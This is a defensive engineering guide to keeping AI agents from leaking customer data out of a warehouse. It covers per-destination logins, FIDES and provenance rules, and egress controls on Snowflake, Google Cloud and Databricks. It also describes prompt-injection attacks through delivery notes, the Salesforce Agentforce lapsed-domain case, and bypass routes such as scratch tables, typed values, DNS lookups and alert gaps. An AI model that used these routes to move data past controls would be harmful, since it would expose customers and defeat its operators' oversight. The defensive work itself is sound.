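Their write rule is too strict for this pipeline because a session can't write to one dataset while it can read unsanitized data from another. If each schema counted as a dataset, the agent couldn't combine orders and customers in analytics.revenue. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that a user could get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed conflict classes that change as data moves. The history rule for reading is still useful for an exploratory agent, since nobody has to predict which tables it will choose.

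### A separate login for each destination

The simplest implementation splits the nightly job between two agents:

| Login | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| revenue_agent | sales.orders, crm.customers | analytics.revenue |
| partner_agent | sales.orders | Partner's bucket |

The retailer moves the storage credential from the old agent to partner_agent. Nothing tracks the data, but the database blocks partner_agent from reading customers, and revenue_agent has no credential for the bucket. An injected delivery note may still mislead either agent, but neither can complete the forbidden movement alone.

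This protection rests on Denning's argument about clearances and on correct grants, rather than on a measured attack rate. The pipeline can still do all its legitimate work because each agent has everything its job requires. The retailer pays for a second agent run and maintains another account, but individual queries don't slow down.

One login per destination is always enough, however many movements there are, if the rules concern only pairs of tables and endpoints. Each login can be given read access to exactly the sources permitted for its destination. A pipeline with thirty sources and five destinations therefore needs at most five logins.

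The grants can still combine into a forbidden path. To check, an administrator can take each of the company's logins and draw an arrow from everything it can read to everything it can write, then look for a route from crm.customers to the bucket. The grants in the table above create no such route. But if someone lets partner_agent read analytics.revenue, a route opens from customers through revenue to the bucket. The check is worth repeating whenever the grants change.

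It won't detect connections outside the database. If a supervising agent holds both credentials or passes messages between the two agents, the retailer is effectively back to using one login.

### Labels that follow the agent's steps

Some agents can't divide their work so neatly. A support agent may read a ticket, look up an order, consult a customer's record and then write to a supplier, all in one conversation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data in the conversation and checks the labels before every tool call.

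A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only readers on both lists may read the result. If the retailer and the partner may read sales.orders but only the retailer may read crm.customers, then only the retailer may read the join. Uploading the join to the partner's bucket would break the rule, so FIDES would block the call.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the customers' delivery notes would be untrusted. FIDES can forbid consequential actions, such as uploads, when untrusted text may have influenced the decision to take them. In a simple agent, this rule would block every consequential action after the model reads one delivery note, because the note may have influenced everything the model does next.

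FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name instead of the order rows and passes that name to the upload tool. Software then inserts the rows and keeps their labels attached. If the planning model needs a fact from the hidden rows, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and the software can restrict that model's reply to yes or no.

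Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. With the GPT-4o model and no label checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The basic agent was as secure as FIDES once it had the checks, but it completed fewer tasks on average. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack:

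| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

FIDES with checks thus completed a share of tasks 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent did. With OpenAI's o1 model, which was better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably handle variables better, but they still couldn't complete a task that the rules forbid, such as paying a bill by following instructions in an untrusted file.

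The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a retailer has to decide which fields to mark before seeing the attacks.

SQL makes labelling harder. The general method in FIDES labels a tool's result, and everything the tool may write to, at least as strictly as everything the tool may read. A tool that runs any SQL statement may read and write every table the account can reach, so the method, applied literally, would give analytics.revenue and every other writable table the label of crm.customers after one query about orders. The retailer would need narrower tools, such as one that reads only orders, or software that works out which tables each statement uses.

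FIDES restricts only explicit flows, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a little from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any outward action once the agent had read confidential data.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, turns the user's request into a program before making any tool calls, according to *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). A malicious delivery note that the agent reads later therefore cannot add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL also labels inputs by origin and checks each tool call as the program runs.

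That suits a nightly job whose steps hardly change. If the partner's system rejected a file because of a missing region, the program would stop unless someone had planned for that case. For the retailer, stopping is better than letting an agent improvise with customer records. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the restricted form of Python in which the plans run, because features such as dynamic typing make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simpler conditions and loops that always end.

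### Rules about how a result was derived

Labels usually attach to whole results or fields. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a system from Columbia University that instead uses provenance, a record of the input rows that contributed to each output row. The system's rules name a source, a destination table (the "sink"), a condition and what to do if the condition fails.

The destination has to be a table, so the retailer would collect outgoing rows in a new table, partner.outbox. A fixed script would upload that table and nothing else, and the agent would no longer hold the storage credential. A rule in the Columbia notation might then be:

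```sql
SOURCE crm.customers
SINK partner.outbox
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT crm.customers.id) >= 20
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

If the agent joins each order to its customer and inserts the result, each row derives from a single customer, so the system removes every row. A regional total based on 8,000 customers passes. The rule doesn't apply to a query that reads only sales.orders, so the ordinary nightly file goes through unchanged.

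Recording the full provenance of every row would be far too slow. Summers and Wu cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times. Their software, Passant, instead rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule's condition while computing the answer. For the rule above, it would add a count of distinct customers to the query, filter out rows with a count below 20, and drop the count before returning the result.

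The condition must depend only on which rows contributed to the result, because a database can run the same query using different plans, and the structure of the provenance changes with the plan. In one example, counting the inputs in that structure would give four under one plan and three under another, although the query's answer was the same.

On TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, enforcing a rule in DuckDB added less than 10% to the running time of every query tested except one, which required a rewrite that slowed it more. The average added time across the queries was close to zero on all five database engines. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the project, cites a 100-millisecond query that took 100.11 milliseconds with a rule in force.

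Summers and Wu also ran 1,000 status updates on records, and 30% of the updates broke a rule about permitted changes. Their system blocked every illegal update and allowed every legal one. Used as a checker, GPT-5.2 did equally well but took about a hundred times as long.

Language models did much worse in DAPLab's test of a tax rule. At each of several settings, two models judged ten queries, half of which broke the rule, and were right at most 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 reached 50% by rejecting every query. Ten queries is a small sample, and the task was also harder, because the checker had to match each deduction to its receipt.

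None of these tests included a prompt injection. Summers and colleagues later adapted the method to agents by treating each tool call as a row that the agent proposes to insert into a table. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and reports which condition failed and where the agent can find permitted data. Across four benchmarks, attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and task completion rose by up to 12.7%.

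The higher completion rate is encouraging, because FIDES completed fewer tasks when it enforced its rules. But the researchers derived many of the rules from the safety requirements of each benchmark task. A language model drafted these rules and people checked them. A company writing its own rules wouldn't have the benchmark's requirements to work from.

Passant also runs outside the database engine, so it can work with many databases. Like any proxy, it controls only the queries that go through it, so the account still needs narrow grants.

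### Intermediate tables

Suppose the agent can write to a scratch table and runs these two statements:

```sql
INSERT INTO analytics.scratch
  SELECT o.id, o.item, c.email
  FROM sales.orders o
  JOIN crm.customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id;

INSERT INTO partner.outbox
  SELECT * FROM analytics.scratch;
```

The first statement reads crm.customers without writing to the outbox, and the second writes to the outbox without mentioning crm.customers. A rule checked against one query at a time applies to neither, so the partner receives the email addresses. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on data flow control, acknowledges that a sequence of queries can break a rule even though no single query does. DAPLab lists intermediate tables among the problems it has yet to solve.

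An agent can also move data without a scratch table, by reading an email address into its conversation and typing it into a later INSERT statement as plain text. Nothing in the database links the two queries. Summers and Wu's rules can require every row in a destination to come from a named source, which would reject a row made up entirely of typed values. But the agent could select a real order number and type an email address beside it. To block this, the rule would have to match every outgoing column to its column in sales.orders, including the item and the quantity.

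Separate logins handle both cases. In the two-agent version, revenue_agent can read the email address but can't reach the bucket, while partner_agent can't read the customer table, the scratch table or the other agent's conversation.

Labels are hard to keep after the session ends. Denning's model allows an object's class to change with its contents, so the class of analytics.scratch would become {sales, crm} when the first statement ran. An agent system that kept this label only in its own memory would lose it by the next night, and the scratch table would look harmless. The label has to be stored with the table, where the agent can't edit it.

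A simpler precaution is to give the agent one scratch schema, treat everything in it as customer data from the start, and empty it after each run. The retailer can also use lineage records to find tables derived from crm.customers, but it should do this before the night's upload, since a scan the next morning would be too late to stop the upload.

### Joins and aggregates

Under strict labeling, data derived from a labeled table gets the same label. If the revenue table is labeled as containing customer data, so is a forecast based on it, and so is a chart based on the forecast. After a few months, the rules may forbid the retailer from sharing almost anything in the analytics schema.

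Suppose the partner wants each order's region so that it can restock the right warehouse. The agent has to look the region up in crm.customers, so the resulting file has the class {sales, crm} and can't be sent to the partner, even though the retailer may be willing to share regions. Marking individual columns wouldn't solve this, because the region is itself a column of customer data, and someone would still have to decide that it may be shared.

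The retailer could make that decision once by adding a region column to sales.orders and filling it through a reviewed job. That job would be a trustworthy program in Bell's sense. It would be allowed to move one kind of value from a strict class to a looser one, and an engineer would have checked that it moved nothing else.

Totals need a similar exception. Brewer and Nash let "sanitized" information flow freely. They assumed that sanitization was possible, but noted that it fails when there is too little data to hide where a figure came from. The rule requiring at least 20 customers sets a minimum for this, but counting contributors isn't enough. For example, MAX(email) on a table of 2,000,000 customers returns one customer's address, the last alphabetically. The outbox therefore also needs fixed numeric columns and a list of permitted calculations, such as sums.

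Even sums can reveal what one person spent. If 21 customers spent $2,100 and 20 of them spent $2,020, the remaining customer spent $80. Both totals meet the minimum of 20 customers, so only a check across queries would catch the problem.

The yes-or-no replies in FIDES have the same weakness when an agent can ask repeatedly. Each reply carries at most one bit, but 21 of them can distinguish 2,097,152 possibilities, enough to single out any customer in the retailer's table. A rule that releases small answers should also limit how many the agent can get.

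### When grants are enough

Separate logins are a strong choice when a company can list its permitted movements by table and endpoint. The administrator uses the database's existing controls, and the limits hold even if an attacker completely controls the model. Denning's clearances also stop implicit flows, unlike FIDES. The retailer's nightly job fits this case, and labels or derivation rules would add maintenance for little benefit.

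Summers and Wu argue that access control can't express many rules that companies need. A hospital may let a doctor read customer profiles and health records but forbid joining the two without the patient's consent. A bank may let an analyst study advisory data and trading data separately but not together. Removing access to either table would stop legitimate work, and separate logins would block joins even when the patient has consented.

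They are right about grants on raw tables, but a reviewed view can cover some of these cases. The hospital could offer a view that joins the two tables only for patients who have consented, and the retailer could offer one that returns regional totals for groups of at least 20 customers. This works if someone can write down the permitted calculation in advance.

An agent that answers analysts' unpredictable questions needs something more flexible. If the work stays inside one database, data flow control suits it better, as long as the agent can't create unlabelled tables and every query goes through the rewriting layer. It is still research software, and its published guarantee covers only single queries that don't use features such as recursion or negation.

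FIDES is more suitable when data passes through email, documents and several tools, because a database rule can't control data outside the database. However, FIDES leaves some tasks unfinished. That matters less for a support agent, which can hand a blocked case to a person, than for a pipeline that has to deliver a file before morning.

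## How are transfers out of the database limited to named endpoints?

Splitting the nightly job between two agents keeps customer records out of the partner's bucket, but revenue_agent could still send them to a different bucket. A customer's delivery note might contain that bucket's address and a working key. Unless the database restricts exports, revenue_agent may be able to copy all of crm.customers there with only its permission to read the table. The retailer therefore needs an allowlist of endpoints as well as an allowlist of tables, and the database or the network has to enforce the endpoint list.

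### Ways out of the warehouse

The most familiar way to move data out of a warehouse is a file export, which writes a query's result to files in a storage bucket. Some platforms also allow writing to an external table, which sends data out because the table's rows are stored in files outside the warehouse. A data share lets another company's account query a table in place, so that company can read the data without a file export. An agent may also be able to save a query's result directly to a table in someone else's cloud project or account.

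Code can also send data out. A database function can call a web service for each row it processes, perhaps to translate a product name. A notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, can send data anywhere its machine can connect. Even looking up a host name sends a message. Before a program connects to a host, it sends a query to a name server to get the host's numeric address, and the query may reach a server that the domain's owner runs. This lookup system is called DNS.

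The agent's model also often runs on an outside provider's servers. When it does, every row the agent reads into its conversation goes to that provider.

| Way out | What can limit it |
|---|---|
| File export | Snowflake's storage integrations, Google's service perimeters, Databricks' list of storage destinations, AWS conditions on the bucket's owner |
| External table | The same limits on storage, and no privilege to create tables |
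| Data share | No privilege to create shares, and Google's domain-restricted sharing |
| Copy to another project or account | Google's service perimeters, AWS conditions on the owner |
| Function that calls a web service | Snowflake's external access integrations, Databricks' network policies |
| Notebook code | The same two, applied to the machine that runs the notebook |
| Name lookup | A name server that answers only for permitted names |
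| Messages to the model provider | A list of permitted providers, and limits on which rows the model reads |

Data shares are easy to overlook because an agent can create one without opening a network connection. Neither of the retailer's agents has the privilege to create one, and neither should get it.

### The rule for the partner's bucket

So far, partner_agent has uploaded the nightly file with its own storage credential. Snowflake can upload the file instead, through a storage integration. Snowflake's *CREATE STORAGE INTEGRATION* describes the integration as an object that stores an identity for cloud storage, with an optional list of allowed or blocked locations. By default, only the top administrator role can create one. A stage, which is a named pointer to a storage location, refers to the integration.

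If the partner's bucket is on S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the rule could look like this:

```sql
CREATE STORAGE INTEGRATION partner_orders
  TYPE = EXTERNAL_STAGE
  STORAGE_PROVIDER = 'S3'
  STORAGE_AWS_ROLE_ARN = 'arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/send-orders'
  STORAGE_AWS_OBJECT_ACL = 'bucket-owner-full-control'
  ENABLED = TRUE
  STORAGE_ALLOWED_LOCATIONS = ('s3://partner-restock/orders/');

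CREATE STAGE shop.sales.partner_drop
  URL = 's3://partner-restock/orders/'
  STORAGE_INTEGRATION = partner_orders;

GRANT USAGE ON STAGE shop.sales.partner_drop TO ROLE partner_agent;

ALTER ACCOUNT SET REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_CREATION = TRUE;
ALTER ACCOUNT SET REQUIRE_STORAGE_INTEGRATION_FOR_STAGE_OPERATION = TRUE;
ALTER USER revenue_agent SET PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL = TRUE;
ALTER USER revenue_agent SET PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES = TRUE;
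```

When partner_agent exports the night's orders to the stage, Snowflake checks the stage's address against the permitted locations. If the address matches, Snowflake uses the retailer's AWS role "send-orders" to write the file. That role needs its own permission on the bucket, which Snowflake verifies before each transfer, according to *Option 1*, Snowflake's guide to S3 access. The agent never handles a storage key. The line ending in "bucket-owner-full-control" lets the partner open the files in its own bucket, which it otherwise couldn't do because the retailer's role creates them.

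The last four commands block ways of getting around the list. In a blog post on preventing exfiltration, Snowflake (2020) describes an employee who types a personal storage address and key directly into an export command. With PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL on, the engine rejects that command. The two account settings stop people from creating or using stages that have no storage integration. These settings apply to the whole company, so before turning them on, the retailer should check whether other jobs rely on such stages.

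PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES blocks exports to storage inside Snowflake, from which a user could download the file. Any user could once set this parameter on their own login, so an agent might have turned it off. Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters* reports that, since a 2025 update, only account administrators can set it. A value set on a single user still overrides the account's value, so administrators can make an exception for one user. The retailer would apply both user settings to partner_agent as well.

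The integration checks only the destination. Any role with access to the stage can export whatever it can read, so revenue_agent must not get that access.

Snowflake also lets an administrator allow every location except those on a blocked list. But if someone mistakenly puts quotation marks around the whole list instead of around each address, Snowflake ignores the list when users create stages.

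### The account behind an address

The rule above specifies the bucket's name and folder but not its owner. S3 bucket names are unique, so the name identifies the partner's bucket as long as that bucket exists. But if the partner deletes it, another AWS customer may be able to take the name. The new owner could then accept the retailer's nightly file, and Snowflake would allow the transfer because the address is still permitted.

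AWS has a condition called aws:ResourceAccount for this. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* explains that it ensures the resource belongs to a specified AWS account. The retailer can add it to the permissions of the "send-orders" role, using the partner's account number:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333" }
}
```

If the bucket's name now changes hands, the upload fails and someone has to find out why.

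A Snowflake integration for Microsoft Azure storage must include a tenant ID, which identifies the organization that owns the storage accounts. Each integration works with only one tenant, so a retailer with two Azure partners would need two integrations.

Programs in the retailer's own AWS network don't go through Snowflake. They may reach S3 through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's network and an AWS service, and the retailer can attach a policy to that endpoint. In the example policy in AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources*, the aws:PrincipalOrgID condition requires the caller to belong to the company's organization, and the aws:ResourceOrgID condition requires the bucket to belong to it too.

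The condition on the caller blocks requests made with planted keys. If an agent uses a stranger's key that it found in a delivery note, AWS treats the request as coming from the stranger's account, so the endpoint policy refuses it. The company can also use an AWS service control policy to restrict its own logins to approved resources, wherever they connect from. That policy wouldn't cover the stranger's key, which isn't one of the company's logins.

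The retailer couldn't copy the AWS example unchanged, because the policy would block the nightly file to the partner's bucket, which belongs to a different organization. AWS advises companies to consider trusted business partners when they define such limits. The retailer could add a second statement that permits uploads to that one folder in account 111122223333. The endpoint policy controls only traffic through the endpoint, so a machine with an open internet connection could reach S3 without going through it.

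Many web services use one host name for all customers, and the key in each request determines whose account receives the data. A firewall that allows the host therefore allows transfers to every account on it. If an agent obtained another customer's key for an approved model provider, it could send order rows to that customer's account, and the network log would show only connections to an approved host. One remedy is a proxy that removes any key the agent supplies and attaches the retailer's own.

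### A lapsed domain on Salesforce's list

Domain names can also change owners. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found that instructions hidden in a web form could lead an agent on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform, to collect customer data and send it out. They also found that Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire. An attacker could have registered the domain and received the data there, SecurityWeek reported.

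Salesforce learned of the flaw on July 28, 2025 and deployed stricter enforcement 42 days later, on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and began to let its agents send data only to addresses on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025).

Salesforce already had an allowlist but had not kept one of its entries current. The retailer can record who owns each domain on its own list and when the registration expires. It can also delete domains that no job uses, since somebody else may control them later.

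### Functions and notebooks in Snowflake

Snowflake uses two objects to control functions and stored procedures that call web services. A network rule lists hosts and ports but, according to Snowflake's *Network rules*, doesn't permit or block anything by itself. An external access integration lets the code connect to the listed hosts and ports, and can also list the stored credentials the code may use.

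If the retailer wanted to translate product names through an outside service, the commands would follow the pattern in Snowflake's *External network access examples*:

```sql
CREATE NETWORK RULE shop.sales.translate_host
  TYPE = HOST_PORT
  MODE = EGRESS
  VALUE_LIST = ('translate.example.com:443');

CREATE EXTERNAL ACCESS INTEGRATION translate_access
  ALLOWED_NETWORK_RULES = (shop.sales.translate_host)
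  ALLOWED_AUTHENTICATION_SECRETS = (shop.sales.translate_key)
  ENABLED = TRUE;
```

The network rule specifies a host and a port but not an account. Snowflake's *External network access overview* presents stored credentials as an alternative to writing them directly in the code, which suggests that programmers can still do so. An agent that writes its own functions might then use a key from somewhere else. It's safer for an engineer to write the translation function and the agent only to call it.

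The list of allowed hosts can permit many more hosts than it names. Snowflake's *CREATE NETWORK RULE* allows one asterisk in a host name, which matches a single level of subdomain. S3 can put the bucket's name at that level, so an asterisk there could match almost every bucket in an AWS region, whoever owns it. The value 0.0.0.0 permits all hosts on the standard web ports, so reviewers should search the rules for it.

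Snowflake Labs' *9 Network & EAI*, a guide to Snowflake's workspace notebooks, explains that notebook code can't connect to outside hosts until someone creates a network rule, binds it to an external access integration and attaches the integration to the notebook. Until then, software package installs hang or fail, so analysts will probably ask for outside access. The administrator can grant them access to the package site alone.

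### Google's service perimeters

Google's VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around chosen cloud projects. According to Google Cloud, Google services inside the perimeter can exchange data freely, but by default they can't copy data to buckets or permanent BigQuery tables outside it. The perimeter is enforced separately from an account's ordinary permissions, so overly broad permissions don't bypass it. It can also block requests from an unapproved network that use a stolen service account key.

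An egress rule makes an exception. If the retailer's warehouse and the partner's bucket were both on Google Cloud, the rule for the nightly file might be:

```yaml
- egressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.create
    resources:
    - projects/PARTNER_PROJECT_NUMBER
  egressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:partner-agent@retailer-prod.iam.gserviceaccount.com
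```

This rule identifies the partner's project and the agent's login, so it covers the account behind the address. But it doesn't name a bucket, so the agent could write to any bucket in the partner's project that accepts its files. Google can also recognize an agent by its own identity instead of a service account, although that option is still in preview, according to Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules*.

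The line that limits the method is important because Google defines egress by the direction of the request, and the data may move either way. A rule that lets a pipeline fetch a supplier's price list could therefore also let it upload data to the supplier, unless the rule allows only reading.

The worked example in Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls for BigQuery* is too broad for the retailer to copy. It lets BigQuery query files in another project's bucket by permitting every storage method for any identity, including callers who haven't signed in. Even the narrower setting "any service account" includes service accounts from other organizations. Google allows a request that satisfies any one of the egress rules, so a single broad rule can allow transfers that the narrower rules would not.

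Choosing the methods is fiddly because one Google service may call another. Google recommends a dry run, in which the perimeter logs violations without blocking them. The retailer can run the nightly job this way, add the methods the job needs, and then turn on enforcement.

The perimeter covers only Google's own services. A program with internet access can still send rows to a third-party API, so the retailer would need a firewall or proxy as well. A rule can name an S3 bucket or Azure storage container, but only for BigQuery Omni, Google's service for querying data held in other clouds. Google also warns that the perimeter doesn't fully control metadata, such as the names of buckets, so those names shouldn't include a customer's name.

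For data shares, Google offers a separate policy called domain-restricted sharing, which limits sharing to people and programs in a particular organization.

### Databricks' network policies

Databricks' egress policies cover connections to both websites and storage from serverless compute, the machines that Databricks runs for its customers. They are available only on its Enterprise tier. Under "restricted access", code can reach the hosts and buckets in the policy, storage locations that administrators have registered in the catalog, and a few built-in destinations. Databricks' *What is serverless egress control?* adds that notebooks and user-defined functions can't open storage directly and must go through the catalog or another Databricks feature.

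Each workspace, the area where a team keeps its notebooks and jobs, can have only one policy. If both of the retailer's agents worked in the same workspace, they would have the same permitted destinations. The retailer would need to give partner_agent its own workspace to prevent revenue_agent from sending data to the partner's address.

The policy also permits some destinations that nobody listed. Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* states that approving a host name allows access to every domain with the same IP address. Unrelated websites often share an address at a hosting company, so one approval may allow access to several of them. Approving a storage provider's base domain could allow access to all of the provider's storage in a region. Databricks also automatically permits access to the buckets of its OpenSharing feature.

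Administrators can also test this kind of policy in a dry run. Databricks then logs most forbidden connections without blocking them, but it still blocks forbidden calls to outside models and tool servers unless the dry run covers all its products. Someone should therefore attempt a forbidden connection after switching on enforcement. The log also has gaps. For example, when a policy blocks access to a registered S3 bucket in another region, Databricks doesn't record the refusal as a blocked storage request, so the retailer would have to check the bucket's own access log.

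Most changes to the list take effect within ten minutes. Switching a running notebook from full to restricted access can take up to 24 hours unless someone shuts down the notebooks and jobs. In an emergency, the retailer should shut them down immediately.

Databricks describes a lightweight alternative that keeps internet access open and blocks individual domains known to be harmful. A blocklist still allows transfers to any domain not on it, so it would do little for the retailer.

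### Name lookups and the model provider

A firewall that checks connections may not stop data from leaving in a DNS lookup, because the name server may already have passed the query to an outside server by the time the firewall refuses the connection. Each lookup can carry only a little data, but an agent can make many. The usual remedy is to give the agent's machine a name server that answers only for permitted names, and to block access to all other name servers.

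The platforms' instructions leave some doubt about whether the name lookup stays inside. In Databricks' test, a request to a blocked host either times out or fails to resolve the name, and neither result proves that the lookup stayed inside. The retailer can check by looking up a name in a domain it owns and seeing whether the query reaches that domain's name server.

Messages to the model provider need a different approach, because the agent can't work without them. In restricted mode, Databricks requires administrators to list an outside provider's host before Databricks model endpoints can call it. Administrators must also list the hosts of outside servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Listing hosts limits which companies receive the data, but not how much.

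The retailer's original list of permitted movements doesn't cover the model provider. If revenue_agent reads 2,000,000 customer records into its conversation, the provider receives them, regardless of the rules about buckets. The agent can instead write one INSERT statement that joins the tables inside the database and adds the totals to analytics.revenue, then read back only the number of rows. If it has to look at examples to fix an error, a view with masked names and email addresses would keep most of the personal data out of the conversation.

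The retailer could also run the model inside its own cloud account. That would shorten the list of outside companies, but the logs of the agent's conversations would then need protection too.

### Google's alerts for agents

Google's Security Command Center looks for threats in a company's cloud projects, including AI agents that send data outside. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes one of its alerts, for an agent that saves BigQuery data outside the organization or project. The alert lists the account, the query, and the source and destination tables. The sample alert is rated high severity and shows a job that has already succeeded, so this control reports a transfer but doesn't prevent it.

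Another page in Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* series covers Cloud SQL, Google's relational database service. Google checks the audit logs for exports that an agent makes to a bucket outside the organization. If this raises an alert, Google recommends, among other steps, contacting the data's owner, considering whether to suspend the account's permissions, and using VPC Service Controls to limit further exports.

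Both alerts work only if Google can tell that the account belongs to an agent. In the two samples, the caller has an agent identity from Google's agent platform. An agent that runs elsewhere and signs in with an ordinary service account may not trigger the alerts, so the retailer should test this with a table of harmless data.

Both alerts also depend on the destination. If the retailer exported the partner's file from Cloud SQL every night, each correct delivery could raise an alert, or 365 a year. People would soon want to silence alerts for that bucket, and they would then miss an export of customer records to it. An exception limited to one pair of source and destination would be safer, if the alerting system allows it.

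The same alert goes off however much data the agent moves. An agent that saved two test rows in an outside BigQuery table would set off the same alert as one that saved all 2,000,000 customer records. The Cloud SQL alert shows whether the agent exported a whole database, some tables or the result of a query, but neither sample contains a count of rows or bytes.

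## What should be counted, and where do the counts come from?

Databases record several counts for each query, and they can point in opposite directions. Suppose revenue_agent runs this query in Snowflake:

```sql
SELECT LISTAGG(email, ',')
FROM crm.customers
WHERE region = 'North';
```

LISTAGG joins many values into one piece of text. Unless the table is sorted by region, the engine scans all 2,000,000 rows to find the northern customers, then returns a single row. If 400,000 customers live in the north and each email address takes 25 bytes with its comma, that row holds 10 MB.

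LISTAGG(email, ',') joins the table's email addresses into a single row, while COUNT(*) returns a single row containing only the number 400,000. The engine scans the table in the same way for both. A monitor that counted rows scanned would therefore treat both queries as huge, and one that counted rows returned would treat both as tiny, but one that counted bytes returned could distinguish them.

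A row can also be large without any special function. If the customer service team stores the full text of each complaint letter in a column, one row of that table holds a whole document.

### Seven possible counts

| Count | What it helps to find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rows scanned | Queries that read through a whole table | Whether any of the data left |
| Rows returned | Data the agent read into its conversation | The size of each row, and copies made inside the database |
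| Rows written | Copies from one table to another | Exported files, and results the agent only read |
| Rows exported | Files sent to a bucket | Extra columns |
| Bytes sent | Wide rows and long documents | Growth hidden by compression |
| Number of queries | Loops and repeated lookups | One query that copies a whole table |
| Distinct people | How many customers a leak would affect | Data that isn't about people, such as prices |

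The retailer should count data at each point where it could leave. For partner_agent, that means counting the rows and bytes exported to the partner's bucket. For revenue_agent, it means counting the rows and bytes returned to the agent, because everything the agent reads into its conversation also goes to the model provider. On a normal night, revenue_agent runs one INSERT and reads back a short confirmation, so even a 1 MB result is worth checking.

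The average number of bytes per row is also useful because a jump in it can suggest that a file's columns have changed. If the partner's usual file has 40,000 rows and takes up 4 MB, each row averages 100 bytes. On a busy sale day, rows and bytes rise together, so the average should stay near 100. Adding a name and an email address to each row might raise it to 145. The comparison works only if the file format and compression stay the same.

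Counting people is harder, because an agent that makes 5,000 single-row customer lookups may have read 5,000 people's records or one person's record 5,000 times. The retailer can count the distinct customer numbers in an outgoing file, but the LISTAGG result above contains none, so the retailer has to count them in the source rows. Summers and Wu's query rewriting could add this count.

Adding up nightly counts of people doesn't give the number of different people covered, because the same customer can appear in more than one file. If each file covers 30,000 customers, thirty nightly files could cover anywhere from 30,000 to 900,000 different people. To count them, the monitor would have to keep the customer IDs from every night, perhaps in coded form, and protect that list like any other customer data.

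### Log fields and delays

Snowflake splits these counts and the related details across three logs, described in its *QUERY_HISTORY view*, *ACCESS_HISTORY view* and *DATA_TRANSFER_HISTORY view*. BigQuery has a view of recent jobs, which Google Cloud's *JOBS view* describes, and audit logs, whose fields are listed in Google Cloud's *BigQueryAuditMetadata*. Databricks' *Query history system table reference* describes the main log on Databricks. PostgreSQL users often install pgAudit, an extension that adds detailed records to the server's ordinary log.

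| Log | Delay | Main counts and their fields |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake query history | Up to 45 minutes | Bytes scanned (bytes_scanned), rows and bytes returned (rows_written_to_result, bytes_written_to_result), rows inserted (rows_inserted), rows exported (rows_unloaded) |
| Snowflake access history | Up to 3 hours | None, but it lists tables, columns and destinations |
| Snowflake data-transfer history | Up to 2 hours | Bytes sent to another cloud or region (bytes_transferred) |
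| BigQuery jobs view | Near real time | Bytes processed (total_bytes_processed), rows inserted, updated and deleted (dml_statistics) |
| BigQuery audit logs | Not specified | Rows output by a query (outputRowCount), bytes exported (totalBytesExtracted) |
| Databricks query history | Usually within an hour | Rows read, returned and written (read_rows, produced_rows, written_rows), bytes written (written_bytes) |
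| PostgreSQL with pgAudit | Almost none | Rows retrieved or changed, if an administrator turns this on |

Snowflake's Information Schema also has a query history without the delay, but it goes back only seven days, while the delayed version goes back a year. The delay matters more if the retailer wants to stop a transfer than if it wants to investigate one afterward.

Snowflake's query history records the bytes a query scanned, but not the rows. Its field for rows returned, rows_written_to_result, is always 1 for statements that change a table. If revenue_agent copied all of crm.customers into a scratch table with an INSERT, this field would show 1 and rows_inserted would show 2,000,000. Older monitoring scripts may use a different field, rows_produced, which Snowflake plans to retire. According to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view (Account Usage)*, rows_produced can exceed the number of rows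 a query affected because it may include rows that Snowflake deleted while reorganizing storage.

The counts are in the query history and the table names are in the access history, so the retailer has to join the two:

```sql
SELECT q.start_time, q.query_tag, q.execution_status,
       q.rows_unloaded, q.bytes_written_to_result,
       a.base_objects_accessed, a.objects_modified
FROM snowflake.account_usage.query_history q
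LEFT JOIN snowflake.account_usage.access_history a
  ON a.query_id = q.query_id
WHERE q.user_name = 'PARTNER_AGENT'
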